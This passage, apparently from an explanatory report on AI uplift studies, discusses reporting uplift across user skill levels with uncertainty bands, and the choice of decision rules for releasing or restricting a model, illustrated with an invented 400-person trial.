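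If participants in an uplift study do well, the developer still doesn't know which users gain. Restricting the model for everyone would be cautious, but it would also deny help to legitimate users. Paskov and colleagues warn that weak studies can lead to unnecessarily burdensome obligations as well as false confidence.

### Reporting the whole curve

An uplift-by-skill curve, reported with its uncertainty, can inform several decisions. A safety team can read off the uplift at the skill level CB-1 specifies, and a government can reweight the curve using its own estimate of who the attackers are. Both can repeat the calculation when those estimates change.

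A trial that measures uplift across the range of skill costs more, because researchers have to recruit people throughout that range. The uncertainty band may also be so wide that a company eager to release a model and a critic who opposes the release can both cite it as support. Publishing which users gain most, and on which tasks, could help attackers. Interviewees suggested tiered reporting, in which trusted reviewers see details that the public does not.

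A developer can prevent the argument over a wide band by choosing the skill level, the limit and the decision rule before the trial. In the invented trial of 400 people, the estimated uplift at a test score of 40 was 9 points, with a band from −2 to 20. If the limit at that score is 10 points, the developer releases the model under a rule that compares the estimate with the limit, but restricts it under a rule that compares the top of the band with the limit.

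Using the top of the band makes the decision more cautious when the estimate is less certain, and it gives the developer a reason to run larger trials. But it can make a model close to the limit almost impossible to clear. If the estimate stayed at 9 points, the trial would need over 100 times as many people to bring the top of the band down to 10. If the estimate were 4 points, about 1,350 people would be enough.

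The choice between these rules depends on whether releasing a dangerous model is worse than restricting a harmless one, and by how much, which is not a statistical question. For weapons that could kill very large numbers of people, the case for using the top of the band is strong. A developer could also apply that rule to bounds at skill levels that no participant had.

Paskov and colleagues recommend basing policy on several studies with complementary designs, and combining uplift estimates with forecasting and scenario analysis when the question changes faster than researchers can run trials. A developer could first test the model alone and with a few skilled AI users. If those tests don't rule out a risk, it could then run a trial with the kind of users the threshold describes. It would need to measure uplift across skill levels when more than one kind of user matters, as it now does for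 companies with separate thresholds for novices and skilled teams.
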